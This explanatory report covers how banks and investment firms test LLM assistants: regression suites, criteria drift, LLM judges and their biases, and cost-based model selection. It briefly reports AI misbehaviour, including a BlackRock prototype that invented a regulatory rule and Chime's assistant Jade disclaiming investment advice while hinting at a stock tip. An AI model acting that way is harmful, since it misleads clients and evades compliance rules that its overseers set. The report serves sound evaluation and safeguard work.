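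The team then gave the system and a human expert the same 25 questions and an hour to answer them. Only the system finished. Elliott says the AI's answers were "much better", and that this persuaded the bank's leaders and control staff to continue. She also says that humans do this task "at 40%" and the AI at 80%, but not whether those scores come from the same test. If they do, the 40-point gap has a margin of error of about 25 points either way, so the AI's lead is probably real but could be fairly small. The human score would also partly measure speed if unanswered questions counted as wrong.

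An early attempt at automatic grading failed. The team ran a thousand questions and used cosine similarity, which represents each text as a vector, or list of numbers, and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Elliott says the team learned "literally nothing" from it. This is probably because such scores mostly reflect topic, so "the client must sign the form" and "the client need not sign the form" would score as very similar.

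The bank settled on a regression suite of 500 questions, which the team ran whenever it wanted to add a rule to the search or change the prompt. At 80% accuracy, a single score on that many questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, though comparing the old and new versions question by question can detect smaller changes.

The pilot lasted nine months. Financial Advisor's *How Morgan Stanley Won the GPT Race* describes a test group of 300 advisers and support staff who asked questions and checked the answers. ThinkAdvisor's *Inside Morgan Stanley's Big AI Test for Advisors* (2023) puts the pilot at 1,000 advisers, out of a workforce of about 16,000 in 2021. The assistant went live on September 18, 2023, using GPT-4 and about 100,000 documents. Estrada's *Morgan Stanley debuts a new tool for employees* (2023) reports that advisers mostly asked it about the bank's research, administrative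 steps such as opening a retirement account, and specialised matters such as how to help a client prepare for marriage.

Elliott describes the bar for release as consistently good answers 80% of the time. That sounds low for a bank, especially one that she says in the same interview is "not budging" on accuracy. She defends it by saying that the users are employees who can judge an answer as they would a Google result, and that the bank had not yet given clients such a system. This defence is reasonable for a research summary that an adviser can check against the cited report, but weaker for a procedure the adviser has never carried out, because a missing step is hard to notice.

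OpenAI describes three other pieces of work:

- Advisers and prompt engineers graded summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to refine its prompts.
- The bank added translation tests for clients who speak other languages. OpenAI doesn't say who graded them, which languages they covered or what changed as a result.
- The bank's staff took the questions and answers to OpenAI and worked with its engineers on retrieval, so that the assistant could cope with a growing document library.

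OpenAI also says the bank ran a regression suite every day to find weaknesses and keep answers compliant. Elliott describes a separate daily check of live answers. Annotators review perhaps a hundred a day, using a rubric to judge whether each answer was accurate and complete, whether it used the right article, and whether a better one existed. They also label the cause of each fault. If many answers suddenly rely on old articles, the team knows to look for a broken date filter. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 points at 80% accuracy, so a one-day drop means little unless it is large or the faults share a cause. By 2025 the bank was using AI to help with annotation, which let it cover thousands of answers.

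### Debrief

In June 2024 the bank announced Debrief, which takes notes in client meetings if the client consents. It uses OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper to transcribe Zoom recordings, and GPT-4 to summarise them, list action items and draft a follow-up email. The adviser edits the email and decides whether to send it.

The bank built test sets for Debrief that covered different types of meeting, and measured whether the system captured the critical action items without introducing errors. Separate sets make sense because a system could do well on routine portfolio reviews and badly on an inheritance meeting where four relatives talk at once. The two requirements conflict, because a system that lists every possible action will miss few real ones but include some that nobody agreed to. OpenAI doesn't report either error rate, the number of meetings, who graded the outputs or what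 the bank changed after the tests.

Debrief's errors are easier to catch than the assistant's because the adviser was at the meeting and can correct the notes from memory. This works only if advisers read the notes carefully, and they have many to read. NBC Bay Area reported that the wealth management division hosts about a million Zoom calls a year. One adviser in the pilot estimated that Debrief saved 30 minutes per meeting, but a single enthusiastic adviser's estimate isn't enough to conclude that it would save the division half a million hours a year.

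### What the published results measure

OpenAI's main reported result is that over 98% of adviser teams use the assistant. In its announcement of Debrief, Morgan Stanley (2024) said that 98% of teams had "adopted" it. In a later account, OpenAI says that nearly all teams use such tools daily, which is a much stronger claim. Neither company says how often someone must use the assistant to count as a user, or whether one user is enough for the whole team to count.

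Usage is also weak evidence of accuracy, because people often use bad internal software when it is all they have. The Information, a news outlet rather than a supplier or the bank, reported after the November 2023 leadership crisis at OpenAI that more advisers were using the chatbot, but some found it easier to phone a colleague.

The other headline figure is that "access to documents has jumped from 20% to 80%". OpenAI doesn't define "access", which could mean the share of documents that the system can search, the share that anybody opens, or the share of questions for which an adviser finds the right document. Elliott gave similar numbers, putting the old assistants' coverage at 10 to 20% of questions and the new one's rate of good answers at 80%. So "access" may mean the share of questions answered, but that's a guess.

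Elliott's interview gives some of the test sizes that OpenAI leaves out, but neither source includes a breakdown of errors or a comparison group. The bank could have used the pilot to compare search times or client follow-up between the 1,000 advisers who had the assistant and the roughly 15,000 who didn't, ideally after picking the 1,000 at random. If it did, it hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the assistant from that of other changes at the bank, or the effect of the testing from that of the model. OpenAI credits the evaluations for the adoption, and they probably helped, but GPT-4 was also a much better tool than a list of prepared answers.

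### A supplier chosen before the tests

The tests that OpenAI and Elliott describe compare versions of one system, and in one case that system with a person. None compares OpenAI's models with another company's. The bank's experience is therefore decent evidence for testing before deployment, but almost none for testing before choosing a model. This is only a mild criticism of the bank's decision, because there were few serious alternatives in 2022, but a bank making the same choice today has several.

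Committing early also left Morgan Stanley dependent on OpenAI. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Morgan Stanley executives discussed what to do if the company collapsed. The Information reported that they considered running the chatbot in-house but dropped the idea over worries about who owned the intellectual property and how the chatbot would run without OpenAI's staff. Morgan Stanley could have used its 500 questions to test how well a replacement worked, but not to resolve the questions of ownership and staffing.

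OpenAI and Morgan Stanley have since worked more closely together. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) names Morgan Stanley and the investment bank Evercore as design partners for a product it now sells to other banks, and says that work with partners will inform further training of its models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*, reports that OpenAI relied on the banks' experts to tell a good demo from usable output. The partnership gives Morgan Stanley a stake in the product's reputation, so other banks should treat its endorsement as a partner's view and run their own tests.

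### Criteria that change during grading

Elliott's team learned what to test partly by reading answers, and researchers have observed the same thing more closely. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners write checks for a system that picked up to three well-known names out of a tweet and described each in a sentence. The practitioners had 100 outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo and up to 40 minutes, and they used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those marks.

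Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started with a rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant had to work out whether a ban on hashtags also ruled out "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One person marked some outputs as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

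Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They also doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and a task about tweets, and the researchers acknowledge the small sample and short sessions. An operations manager who has opened client accounts for ten years presumably has firmer standards than somebody grading tweets for the first time. Still, it is easy to believe that people change their criteria as they judge outputs, and this fits what happened at Morgan Stanley.

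Drift makes a bank's test stricter when the team adds a criterion after discovering an error, but easier to pass when the team relaxes a rule because the system keeps breaking it. Relaxing a rule for that reason is like setting the pass mark after seeing the score. Sometimes a rule should be relaxed because it was silly to begin with, but the team should have to give a reason other than the system's failure rate.

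Later research supports adding criteria over time. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that extends a rubric during a model's training as new weaknesses appear. The extended rubrics required evidence and penalised needless detail more often than the original human-written ones. A language model made this comparison, so the finding is suggestive at best. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring rules from examples. Its developers argue that discovering criteria is not enough, because the rules must also fit together and give every input a score, including the awkward ones.

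The graders may be unreliable. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated a chatbot's answers over three rounds kept disagreeing, and they tended to give higher ratings to dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. Advisers grading research summaries could easily do the same.

Graders can also become more generous over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated research ideas in two waves. The researchers tuned an LLM evaluator to the first wave's ratings and used it to select new ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave. But the scientists also rated one unchanged, human-written idea 0.44 points higher the second time, and after adjusting for each person's drift, the researchers found no lasting gain. A bank that grades answers every day could use the same control by adding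 a few old answers to each month's batch without telling the graders. If the scores for those rise too, at least part of the improvement comes from more generous grading.

### Whether to write the tests first

If criteria shift this much, writing tests before building anything may waste effort. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Q: Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "Generally no". They argue that language models can fail in so many ways that a team can't predict what will break, so they advise writing tests for errors the team has found rather than imagined. They make an exception for constraints where success is clear from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor. Shankar also led the criteria drift study, so the advice and the research aren't independent.

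In the Scale interview, Elliott argued that a team should have a full evaluation suite before it starts to build, because a team that builds for too long without one may find that its system is useless to real users. Scale's Sam Denton disagreed, because "you learn so much on the job". Yet Elliott's own team did roughly what Denton recommends. It built a proof of concept, let experts try it, sorted the errors, and only then assembled the 500 questions. Her argument really supports knowing what the system is for before building it, and Denton didn't argue against that.

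Anthropic similarly argues for starting early. Product requirements naturally become test cases at the beginning, but a team that waits has to infer what success means from a system already in use. Anthropic acknowledges that its own coding tool, Claude Code, began with fast iteration on user feedback and got evals later. OpenAI's primer also recommends that teams write down what success means before counting the errors in an early version.

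There is less disagreement here than the slogans suggest. Before building anything, a bank can set the objective, the errors it will not accept, and the limits on cost and latency. For an assistant that explains how to open an account, it can decide at the start that every answer must cite the current procedure and include every required step. It probably won't foresee that the search will rank a popular article from three years ago above last month's update. When that happens, it can add a check and regrade the earlier answers under the new rule so that scores from before and after are comparable. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers do this when they revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays.

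Waiting for errors to appear works poorly when they are rare and expensive. If an assistant leaves out a legally required step in one of every 500 answers, a team that reads 100 answers has about an 82% chance of never seeing the error. A compliance officer could have named that error before the project started, and the bank can write test questions that target it.

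## BlackRock and Nubank: testing rules of behaviour and checking the automated grader

At a May 2025 conference run by LangChain, two BlackRock engineers explained how they test Aladdin Copilot, an assistant for investment professionals that they built with LangChain's software. Vicente Valdez and Rosales (2025), in *LangChain Interrupt 2025 Aladdin Copilot*, say their team is "very paranoid" about telling users the wrong thing and tests every behaviour it writes into the copilot's instructions. Their deliberately simple example was "You must never provide investment advice", a rule that a compliance officer can name before a project starts.

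### How the copilot answers a question

Aladdin is investment management software that BlackRock uses and also sells to hundreds of clients in 70 countries. It has about 100 applications and 50 to 60 engineering teams, each responsible for one area, such as trading. The copilot's engineers are not experts in those areas, so they let each team add its own tools. A tool can be a direct link to an existing Aladdin service or, for a complicated job, an agent (a program in which a model carries out several steps) that the team builds. The copilot's registry holds a couple of thousand tools.

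Suppose a user asks how much exposure a portfolio has to aerospace. The copilot checks the question for toxic or off-topic content and for personal data. It then narrows its registry to 20 or 30 tools that the user has permission to use, because the planning step works badly with more than 40 or 50. A model (GPT-4 at the time of the talk) picks a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer or stops without one. Finally, the copilot checks the answer for invented facts and shows the user that the exposure is 5%.

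Any of these steps can go wrong, including the last check, which can block a correct answer. If five steps each worked 98% of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would work only about 90% of the time. So BlackRock tests both individual instructions and the full path from question to answer.

### From a rule to a daily test

The rule about advice is hard to apply because it is not always clear what counts as advice. "Aerospace is 5% of the portfolio" is information, but "5% is high for a fund like this" is harder to classify. *Building a Responsible AI Platform for Capital Markets* (2024), a summary by the software company ZenML of a talk by a BlackRock senior vice president, reports that US rulings and guidelines do not explicitly separate the two. BlackRock's product team and lawyers went through rulings from the SEC and from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, to work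 out their own definition. They used it to build a guardrail, a filter that screens questions or answers while people are using the system.

A test needs the same kind of definition, and engineers should not write it alone. Husain calls it "a recipe for disaster" when developers try to act as the expert. At BlackRock, subject experts help engineers assemble the test questions, many of them synthetic (invented for the test). LLM judges then decide whether the copilot's answers follow the rule.

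Vicente Valdez and Rosales give few details of these steps, but Chime, a US financial technology company with 9.5 million members, has described how it tests the same rule for its assistant, Jade. In ZenML's *Building an AI Financial Co-Pilot with Compliance-Driven Evaluation* (2026), the process starts with a structured document that Chime's legal and compliance staff write in their own language. For investment advice, it says:

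- Jade must not make personalised recommendations about investments.
- The legal basis is the Investment Advisers Act.
- Jade may offer general education about investing, or information about the user's own cash flow.
- Typical questions include "Should I buy Nvidia?" and "Should I sell my crypto?"

Engineers feed the document into Giskard, an open-source tool that generates 20 to 40 questions designed to provoke a bad answer. In one, the user has $5,000 saved and asks which stocks to buy. The engineers also copy the prohibitions and permitted alternatives into a standard prompt for the judge, which marks each answer pass or fail.

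Some answers refused to give advice but then hinted at it. Jade would say that it couldn't give investment advice, but that Nvidia had "been on a tear". A script that looked for a refusal would pass this answer, so the judge has to assess the whole answer. The test also needs questions that the assistant should answer, because an assistant that refused everything would never break the rule.

Forty questions are enough to find common failures but too few to show that failures are rare. Even if an assistant passed all 40, it could fail about 7% of similar questions, at the usual 95% confidence level. Another weakness of Chime's method is that the questions and the judge's instructions come from the same document. If the lawyers left pensions out of it, the generator might not produce a question about them, and the judge might pass a bad answer. Chime acknowledges that real users' questions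 are much messier than generated ones, and its lawyers and engineers review results together to find gaps.

BlackRock runs these tests as a regression suite every day and on every pull request (a proposed code change awaiting approval). Many developers work on the copilot at once, and one who rewrites an instruction to improve answers about bonds could easily weaken the instruction about advice.

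Microsoft says that Aladdin Copilot will not give investment advice, and BlackRock says in a legal notice on its product page, *Aladdin Copilot*, that it does not provide personalised advice through Aladdin. Neither company has published how often the copilot breaks the rule in tests, how many questions the tests contain, or how often the judge agrees with BlackRock's experts.

### Testing the whole path

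A copilot can follow every rule and still fetch the wrong number. To test the full path from question to answer, BlackRock gives its teams a standard test format. The team first describes the situation: which Aladdin application the user has open, what is on the screen, which settings apply, and what the user and copilot have already said. It then supplies the question, the expected answer and the steps that should lead to that answer.

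In the engineers' example, a user wants to know how many BlackRock shares a portfolio can buy. With some invented details added, the test might look like this:

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Screen | Trading application, with Portfolio 1 open |
| Chat history | The user has just asked about Portfolio 1's exposure to financial companies |
| Question | "How many BlackRock shares can I buy?" |
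| Expected step, compliance | Find how many more shares the portfolio's limits allow: 4,000 |
| Expected step, cash | Find how many shares the available cash would cover: 2,500 |
| Expected answer | 2,500 |

The user doesn't name the portfolio, so the copilot has to take it from the screen or the chat history. The two checks can run in parallel because neither depends on the other, but the answer needs the results of both.

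If the copilot skips the compliance check, it still answers 2,500 and passes a test of the final answer alone. But if the portfolio has cash for 6,000 shares the next week, the same mistake leads the copilot to tell the user to buy 2,000 more than the limits allow. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct-looking answer can hide a skipped check or a misused tool. Comparing the copilot's steps with the expected ones catches the mistake while it is still harmless. The expected steps need maintenance, however. If a team later builds one tool that returns both figures, somebody has to update the steps or the test will fail a good answer.

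Answering this question also comes close to breaking the rule about advice. The copilot should say how many shares the portfolio can buy, but not whether to buy them. An overly strict judge might mark the correct answer as a violation.

Every team that adds a tool has to supply tests of this kind. BlackRock runs them every night and sends each team the results for its own tools. A team needs these reports even when it has changed nothing, because another team may have added a tool with a similar description, and the model may now choose that one instead. ZenML's *Agentic AI Architecture for Investment Management Platform* (2025) points out that the system depends on teams writing thorough tests. Some teams will presumably write only a few easy tests to get their tool accepted, and passing those shows very little.

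### The regulatory rule that did not exist

BlackRock's senior vice president described a failure that neither kind of test would necessarily have caught. The firm was trying out an early prototype of an AI agent platform with a few employees. The prototype had two basic guardrails, which the team had added to satisfy legal and compliance. When the team let more people use it, the model made up a regulatory rule. It is unclear from ZenML's summary whether the platform was part of Aladdin Copilot.

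None of the existing checks tested for invented rules. A person noticed this one by chance while reviewing a different kind of anomaly. The speaker worried that a portfolio manager could have repeated the rule in a client memo or a board meeting, and that it could eventually have affected decisions about people's retirement savings.

A simple script can handle part of this problem by looking up every rule the model cites in a list of real rules and holding back the answer if any are missing. The script would not catch a real rule that the model describes wrongly, which takes an expert or a judge with the text of the rule.

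ZenML reports that BlackRock now requires all its AI applications to use the same eight guardrails. These cover toxic content, attempts to override the instructions, bias, off-topic questions, personal data, investment advice, invented facts and sensitive questions about BlackRock. Teams must also supply test cases with accepted answers, and human reviewers check a sample of live outputs.

The firm reports no regulatory incidents. This is somewhat reassuring, but the invented rule did not lead to an incident either, so the absence of incidents doesn't show whether the firm has good controls or has been lucky.

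BlackRock also reports that the wait for compliance approval, measured from the day the engineers finish to the day compliance signs off, fell from eight weeks to two. Over the same period, lawyers and compliance staff began joining projects while the product requirements were being written. Some of their review now happens before the measured wait begins, so the total amount of review may not have fallen. The change is probably still worthwhile, because a lawyer who objects to a requirement in the first month saves the engineers from building it. But the figure reflects the whole new way of working, and ZenML does not say how many projects it covers.

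The talk is probably more recent than 2024, the date ZenML gives it. ZenML puts BlackRock's assets at over $13 trillion, while the engineers gave a figure of over $11 trillion in May 2025.

### Nubank's six versions of a judge

BlackRock and Chime both rely on LLM judges, and an inaccurate judge can hide a bad system's faults or delay a good system. Even LangChain's *Recap of Interrupt 2025* (2025), which promotes the company's tools for building judges, says judges can be faulty. Nubank, a digital bank with almost 120 million customers in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia, compared its judge's grades with people's and published the scores.

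Nubank's customers can send money by text, speech or image. An instruction such as "send $100 to my brother" is risky if the customer has two brothers, and the system also has to notice words like "tomorrow". Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Building Reliable Agents*, says the bank handles between a few hundred thousand and a few million such transactions a day. People could not label enough of them to maintain quality, even by sampling, so the team set out to build an automated grader as good as its human labellers.

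The bank scored the judge with F1, which combines two measures. For a judge that looks for inaccurate answers, precision is the share of the answers it flags that really are inaccurate, and recall is the share of all inaccurate answers that it flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A judge that flagged everything would have perfect recall but very low precision, and so a low F1.

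| Test | What the team changed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple prompt, GPT-4o mini (a small, cheap model), no fine-tuning | 51% |
| 2 | Fine-tuned the model | 59% |
| 3 | Rewrote the prompt | 70% |
| 4 | Moved to GPT-4o, a larger model | Not stated |
| 5 | Rewrote the prompt again | 80% |
| 6 | Changed the fine-tuning again | 79% |
| | Human labellers | 80% |

A couple of developers did all this in about two weeks. Rewriting the prompt produced the largest gain of any single published change, 11 points. The team had already fine-tuned the model by then, and might have found the fine-tuning unnecessary if it had rewritten the prompt first. These results don't show whether this is true, because each test built on the one before.

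The team kept version 6 although its score was a point lower, because it caught more of the inaccurate information. Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are inaccurate:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers caught | 72 | 90 |
| Inaccurate answers missed | 28 | 10 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 8 | 38 |
| Precision | 90% | 70% |
| Recall | 72% | 90% |
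| F1 | 80% | 79% |

Judge B creates more work for the people who check flagged answers, but lets through about a third as many errors. A bank moving customers' money would normally prefer B. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which suits few banking tasks, so a bank should look at precision and recall separately before it compares F1 scores.

Mukhopadhyay tells the audience to think of F1 loosely as accuracy, and ZenML's *Building an AI private banker with agentic systems for customer service* reports the human score as "80% human accuracy". The two measures can differ widely. Judge A is right about 964 of the 1,000 answers, so its accuracy is 96%. F1 also depends on how common errors are. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were inaccurate and Judge B made mistakes at the same rates, its F1 would fall to about 45%, because false alarms would outnumber the errors it caught. A bank that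 tests its judge on a set with many errors should expect a much lower F1 in live use.

Nubank's result is encouraging, but the talk does not give the number of labelled cases, so the one-point gap between the judge and people may be noise. It also leaves out whether the team used the same cases for all six tests, which would inflate the later versions' scores, and what the human labellers' 80% was measured against, presumably a more careful set of labels. Even with equal scores, people and the judge could make different mistakes. People might mix up two brothers when they are tired, while a judge might misread the same regional expression every time, which would hurt one group of customers more than the rest.

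### Judge biases and their remedies

Some of a judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Payzun and colleagues, who work at the Italian consultancy Prometeia, list 19 known problems with LLM judges and a remedy for each, as part of a wider scheme for validating financial AI. They do not measure how large each problem is. These seven can directly change a score:

| Bias | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
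| Position | The judge favours the answer it reads first | Randomise the order, or grade both orders |
| Verbosity | A long, weak answer beats a short, accurate one | Make conciseness a criterion and allow for length |
| Authority | Confident references raise the score, even if they are invented | Check facts separately from style |
| Sentiment | A polite answer gets a higher score | Write criteria about substance |
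| Self-enhancement | The judge prefers answers from its own model family | Use judges from different families |
| Style over substance | A fluent but false answer scores well | Add separate factual checks |
| Prompt sensitivity | New wording in the judge's instructions changes the score | Keep a record of each version and try several wordings |

Position bias matters only when a judge compares two answers, as in some of Nubank's offline tests. A bank that runs such comparisons can present each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. Authority and style biases matter more for a rule like BlackRock's. An answer that opens with a polite refusal and a reference to the law looks compliant, and a judge may give it credit for that even if it ends with a share tip.

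DataRobot's *Judging judges* describes how the company, which sells AI software, thought its new systems had achieved breakthrough accuracy on tests including FinanceBench. Its researchers then examined the grading more closely and found that their automated judges could mark confident but wrong answers as correct. They built a set of human-labelled answers to test the judges.

Self-enhancement is most damaging when a firm is choosing a supplier. If a bank uses an OpenAI model to judge answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, the bias directly distorts the comparison the bank is trying to make. A panel of judges from several developers reduces the problem, but Payzun and colleagues warn that judges can agree on a wrong answer because they were trained on similar data. They advise sending cases where the judges strongly disagree to an expert instead of averaging the scores.

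Averaging one judge's scores across criteria can also hide a serious error. ZenML describes a test of an AI system that drafts reports on suspected financial crime, in which one draft invented police reports and illicit activities. The judge correctly gave it 1 for the criterion about invented facts, but the draft's average across all criteria was 2.5, which on its own would suggest a mediocre report.

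Even after fixing these biases one at a time, a firm still needs to compare the judge's verdicts with an expert's. Willison (2024), in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, summarises Husain's method, in which one expert marks each output yes or no and writes a critique explaining why. LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Corrections* recommends adding human corrections to the judge's prompt as examples, then tracking how often the judge agrees with people. LangChain sells a feature that does this, though a spreadsheet would be enough for a small test. Either way, the firm should measure agreement on held-out answers.

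The judge is not always wrong when Chime's lawyers overrule its verdict. ZenML reports that the team considers whether to fix Jade's own prompt, the question generator, the judge's template, or the lawyers' definition, which may have been too vague. Fixing the template also helps with every other rule that uses it.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

Once a bank knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the measured pass rate for those errors. Epidemiologists use the same method, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

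The bank needs two figures from a sample that experts have graded. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. (Specificity is therefore the same thing as Judge B's recall in the F1 example, because that judge was looking for bad answers.) The judge's passes consist of the good answers it recognises and the bad answers it lets through, so

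observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 78% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true rate is 0.58 / 0.70, or about 83%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 829 would then be good. The judge would pass 746 of those and 34 of the 171 bad ones, which makes 780, or 78%. The uncorrected score is too low because the judge rejects more good answers (83) than it passes bad ones (34).

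The corrected figure has a wide margin of error. If experts graded 200 good answers and 50 bad ones to measure the judge's accuracy, and the judge then graded 1,000 new answers, the 95% range around 83% would run from about 76% to 90%. Without the correction, the margin would appear to be less than 3 points either way. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the small expert sample, so having the judge grade another 10,000 answers would not narrow the range much.

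A weak judge makes this far worse. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. If the two figures add up to exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. The judge then passes good and bad answers equally often, so no calculation can recover a pass rate from its results.

The correction can produce an impossible result, such as a rate of 107% if the judge in the main example passed 95% of answers. A judge that passes only 90% of good answers should never pass 95% of a large batch, so either chance has played a part or the judge's sensitivity has changed since the bank measured it.

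Such changes are likely whenever the bank tests a new model, because the new model makes different mistakes in a different style. For example, the judge might pass 78% of the answers from each of two systems. For the first, the judge's specificity is 0.8, and the true pass rate is 83%. The second comes from the judge's own model family, and the judge lets more of its bad answers through, so specificity is only 0.6 and the true pass rate is 76%. A buyer who applied the first system's correction to both would call them equal and miss a gap of 7 points. To compare the systems fairly, experts have to grade a sample from each.

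The formula also assumes that the experts' labels are correct. If labellers make as many mistakes as Nubank's apparently did, sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with flawed labels, and the corrected rate is unreliable too. Double grading, as for a golden set, reduces this problem.

The correction is close to useless for a rule that the system should almost never break. Suppose a copilot gives prohibited investment advice in 10 of 10,000 answers. The judge catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers, or about 100. The measured violation rate would be 1.08%, more than ten times the true rate of 0.1%. The correction formula can recover the true rate, but if the bank had measured the false-alarm rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected figure would be 0.23%. According to the sample size formula for golden sets, experts would have to grade about 38,000 harmless answers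 to measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

Compliance staff would do better to read all 108 flagged answers, which would take about a day and turn up 8 of the 10 violations. The other two are among the 9,892 answers the judge passed, and a random check of a few hundred of those would probably miss them.

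## Balyasny and the choice between accuracy, cost and speed

A firm with a grader it trusts still has to weigh a model's accuracy against its cost and speed. The most accurate model may cost ten times as much as the next most accurate, or be so slow that analysts stop using it. The hedge fund firm Balyasny Asset Management chooses a model separately for each task, according to OpenAI's *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026).

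Balyasny has about 180 investment teams, and a central group of 20 researchers, engineers and finance specialists builds AI tools for them. Before putting a model into production, the group uses the firm's own benchmarks, tools and data to test it on at least 12 dimensions. OpenAI names four of them: forecasting accuracy, numerical reasoning, scenario analysis and robustness to noisy inputs. After these tests, Balyasny adopted GPT-5.4 for its research system, alongside internal models.

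OpenAI gives no scores, prices or response times, and it doesn't name the models that lost. It also doesn't say which tasks went to the internal models, which would be the best evidence that choosing a model for each task was worthwhile. OpenAI praises GPT-5.4 for multi-step planning, tool use and fewer invented facts, but none of these is among the four named dimensions, so a reader can't tell how well the model forecasts or handles numbers.

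Balyasny has published results on usage and time, while Bridgewater has published cost figures. About 95% of Balyasny's investment teams use its system, and a tool that analyses central bank speeches cut one job from two days to about 30 minutes. These figures compare AI with the work it replaced, so they don't show whether a rival model would have done as well for less. Balyasny, like Morgan Stanley, is an OpenAI design partner, so its praise for GPT-5.4 comes from a partner.

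A firm with 12 scores for each model also has to combine them. A plain average would give robustness to noise the same weight as forecasting, whatever the task. The firm could instead convert errors and delays into money.

### The price of a mistake

Suppose the imaginary bank runs two models on its 400 held-out covenant questions. Model A gets 95% right and costs $0.40 a question. Model B gets 91% right and costs $0.03. Under the limits that the bank set in advance, A just passes on accuracy and cost, and B fails on accuracy. But those limits don't take account of what a mistake costs. For that, the bank can calculate

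expected cost per question = price + error rate × loss per error

| Loss per error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.65 | $0.48 |
| $9.25 | $0.86 | $0.86 |
| $50 | $2.90 | $4.53 |

The break-even cost of an error is the extra price divided by the reduction in the error rate, or $0.37 / 0.04 = $9.25. B is the better buy if an error costs less than that, and A is if it costs more.

The loss per error is the hardest number to find. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define it as the amount a user would pay to avoid one error. For medical diagnosis, they take an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. That figure leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so it is probably too low.

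The bank can make a similar estimate. If a mistake only means that a credit officer paid $60 an hour has to redo ten minutes' work, the mistake costs $10, which already puts A slightly ahead. A missed covenant costs far more. If 3% of borrowers break such a covenant unnoticed, and each case costs the bank $20,000 on average, the expected loss is $600 per missed covenant.

A single error rate can therefore lead a bank to choose the wrong model. Suppose A misses three covenants and B misses one, and all their other errors cost $10 each. A's expected cost is then about $5.30 a question and B's about $2.40, even though B makes 16 more errors. These counts of missed covenants are much too small to justify a purchase, but they show why the bank should price expensive errors separately.

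Zellinger and Thomson advise firms that automate meaningful human work to use the most powerful model available. They tested six models on hard mathematics questions. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost 10 to 100 times as much as the others, but they were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20, according to the results section (the abstract gives $0.01). The advice made sense when even a strong model's answer cost between $0.01 and $0.10. It is less convincing for agents that read dozens of filings and cost several dollars per question, especially as the most expensive agent is often not the most accurate.

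### Human review and waiting time

Human review reduces the number of harmful errors, but it can easily cost more than the model. Suppose a credit officer takes two minutes ($2) to check each answer, catches 90% of errors, and needs another eight minutes ($8) to correct each one caught. If an uncaught error costs $50, the total expected cost per question is $3.01 with A and $3.13 with B. Using A without review would cost slightly less, at $2.90. If an uncaught error costs $500, review reduces A's expected cost per question from $25.40 to $5.26.

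Review also weakens the case for the more accurate model, because the officer catches most of the extra errors the less accurate one makes. In this example, review raises the break-even between A and B from $9.25 to $20.50.

Review is better value if the bank checks only the answers most likely to contain an expensive mistake. About a quarter of A's answers are "none", and checking only these costs an average of $0.50 per question. With three missed covenants at $600 each, it would save about $4 per question. This depends on the officer staying alert through a long run of correct answers, which the bank should test by inserting some known errors.

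Waiting also adds to the cost if the analyst does nothing else in the meantime. If A takes 40 seconds longer than B, an analyst who costs $60 an hour adds $0.67 to A's cost, which raises the break-even without review from $9.25 to about $26. The delay adds no cost when the job runs overnight.

Some latency limits are absolute, for example when another program stops waiting after 30 seconds. In that case, the bank should drop any model that breaks the limit before comparing expected costs. It should check the slowest answers as well as the average. When Pauli and colleagues timed three models on research into listed companies, the averages were between 91 and 109 seconds, but one in ten answers from each model took at least 172 seconds.

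### Models that no rival beats on every measure

A firm comparing many models can first discard any model if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier. The firm can draw up this list without knowing the loss per error, but needs that figure to choose from it.

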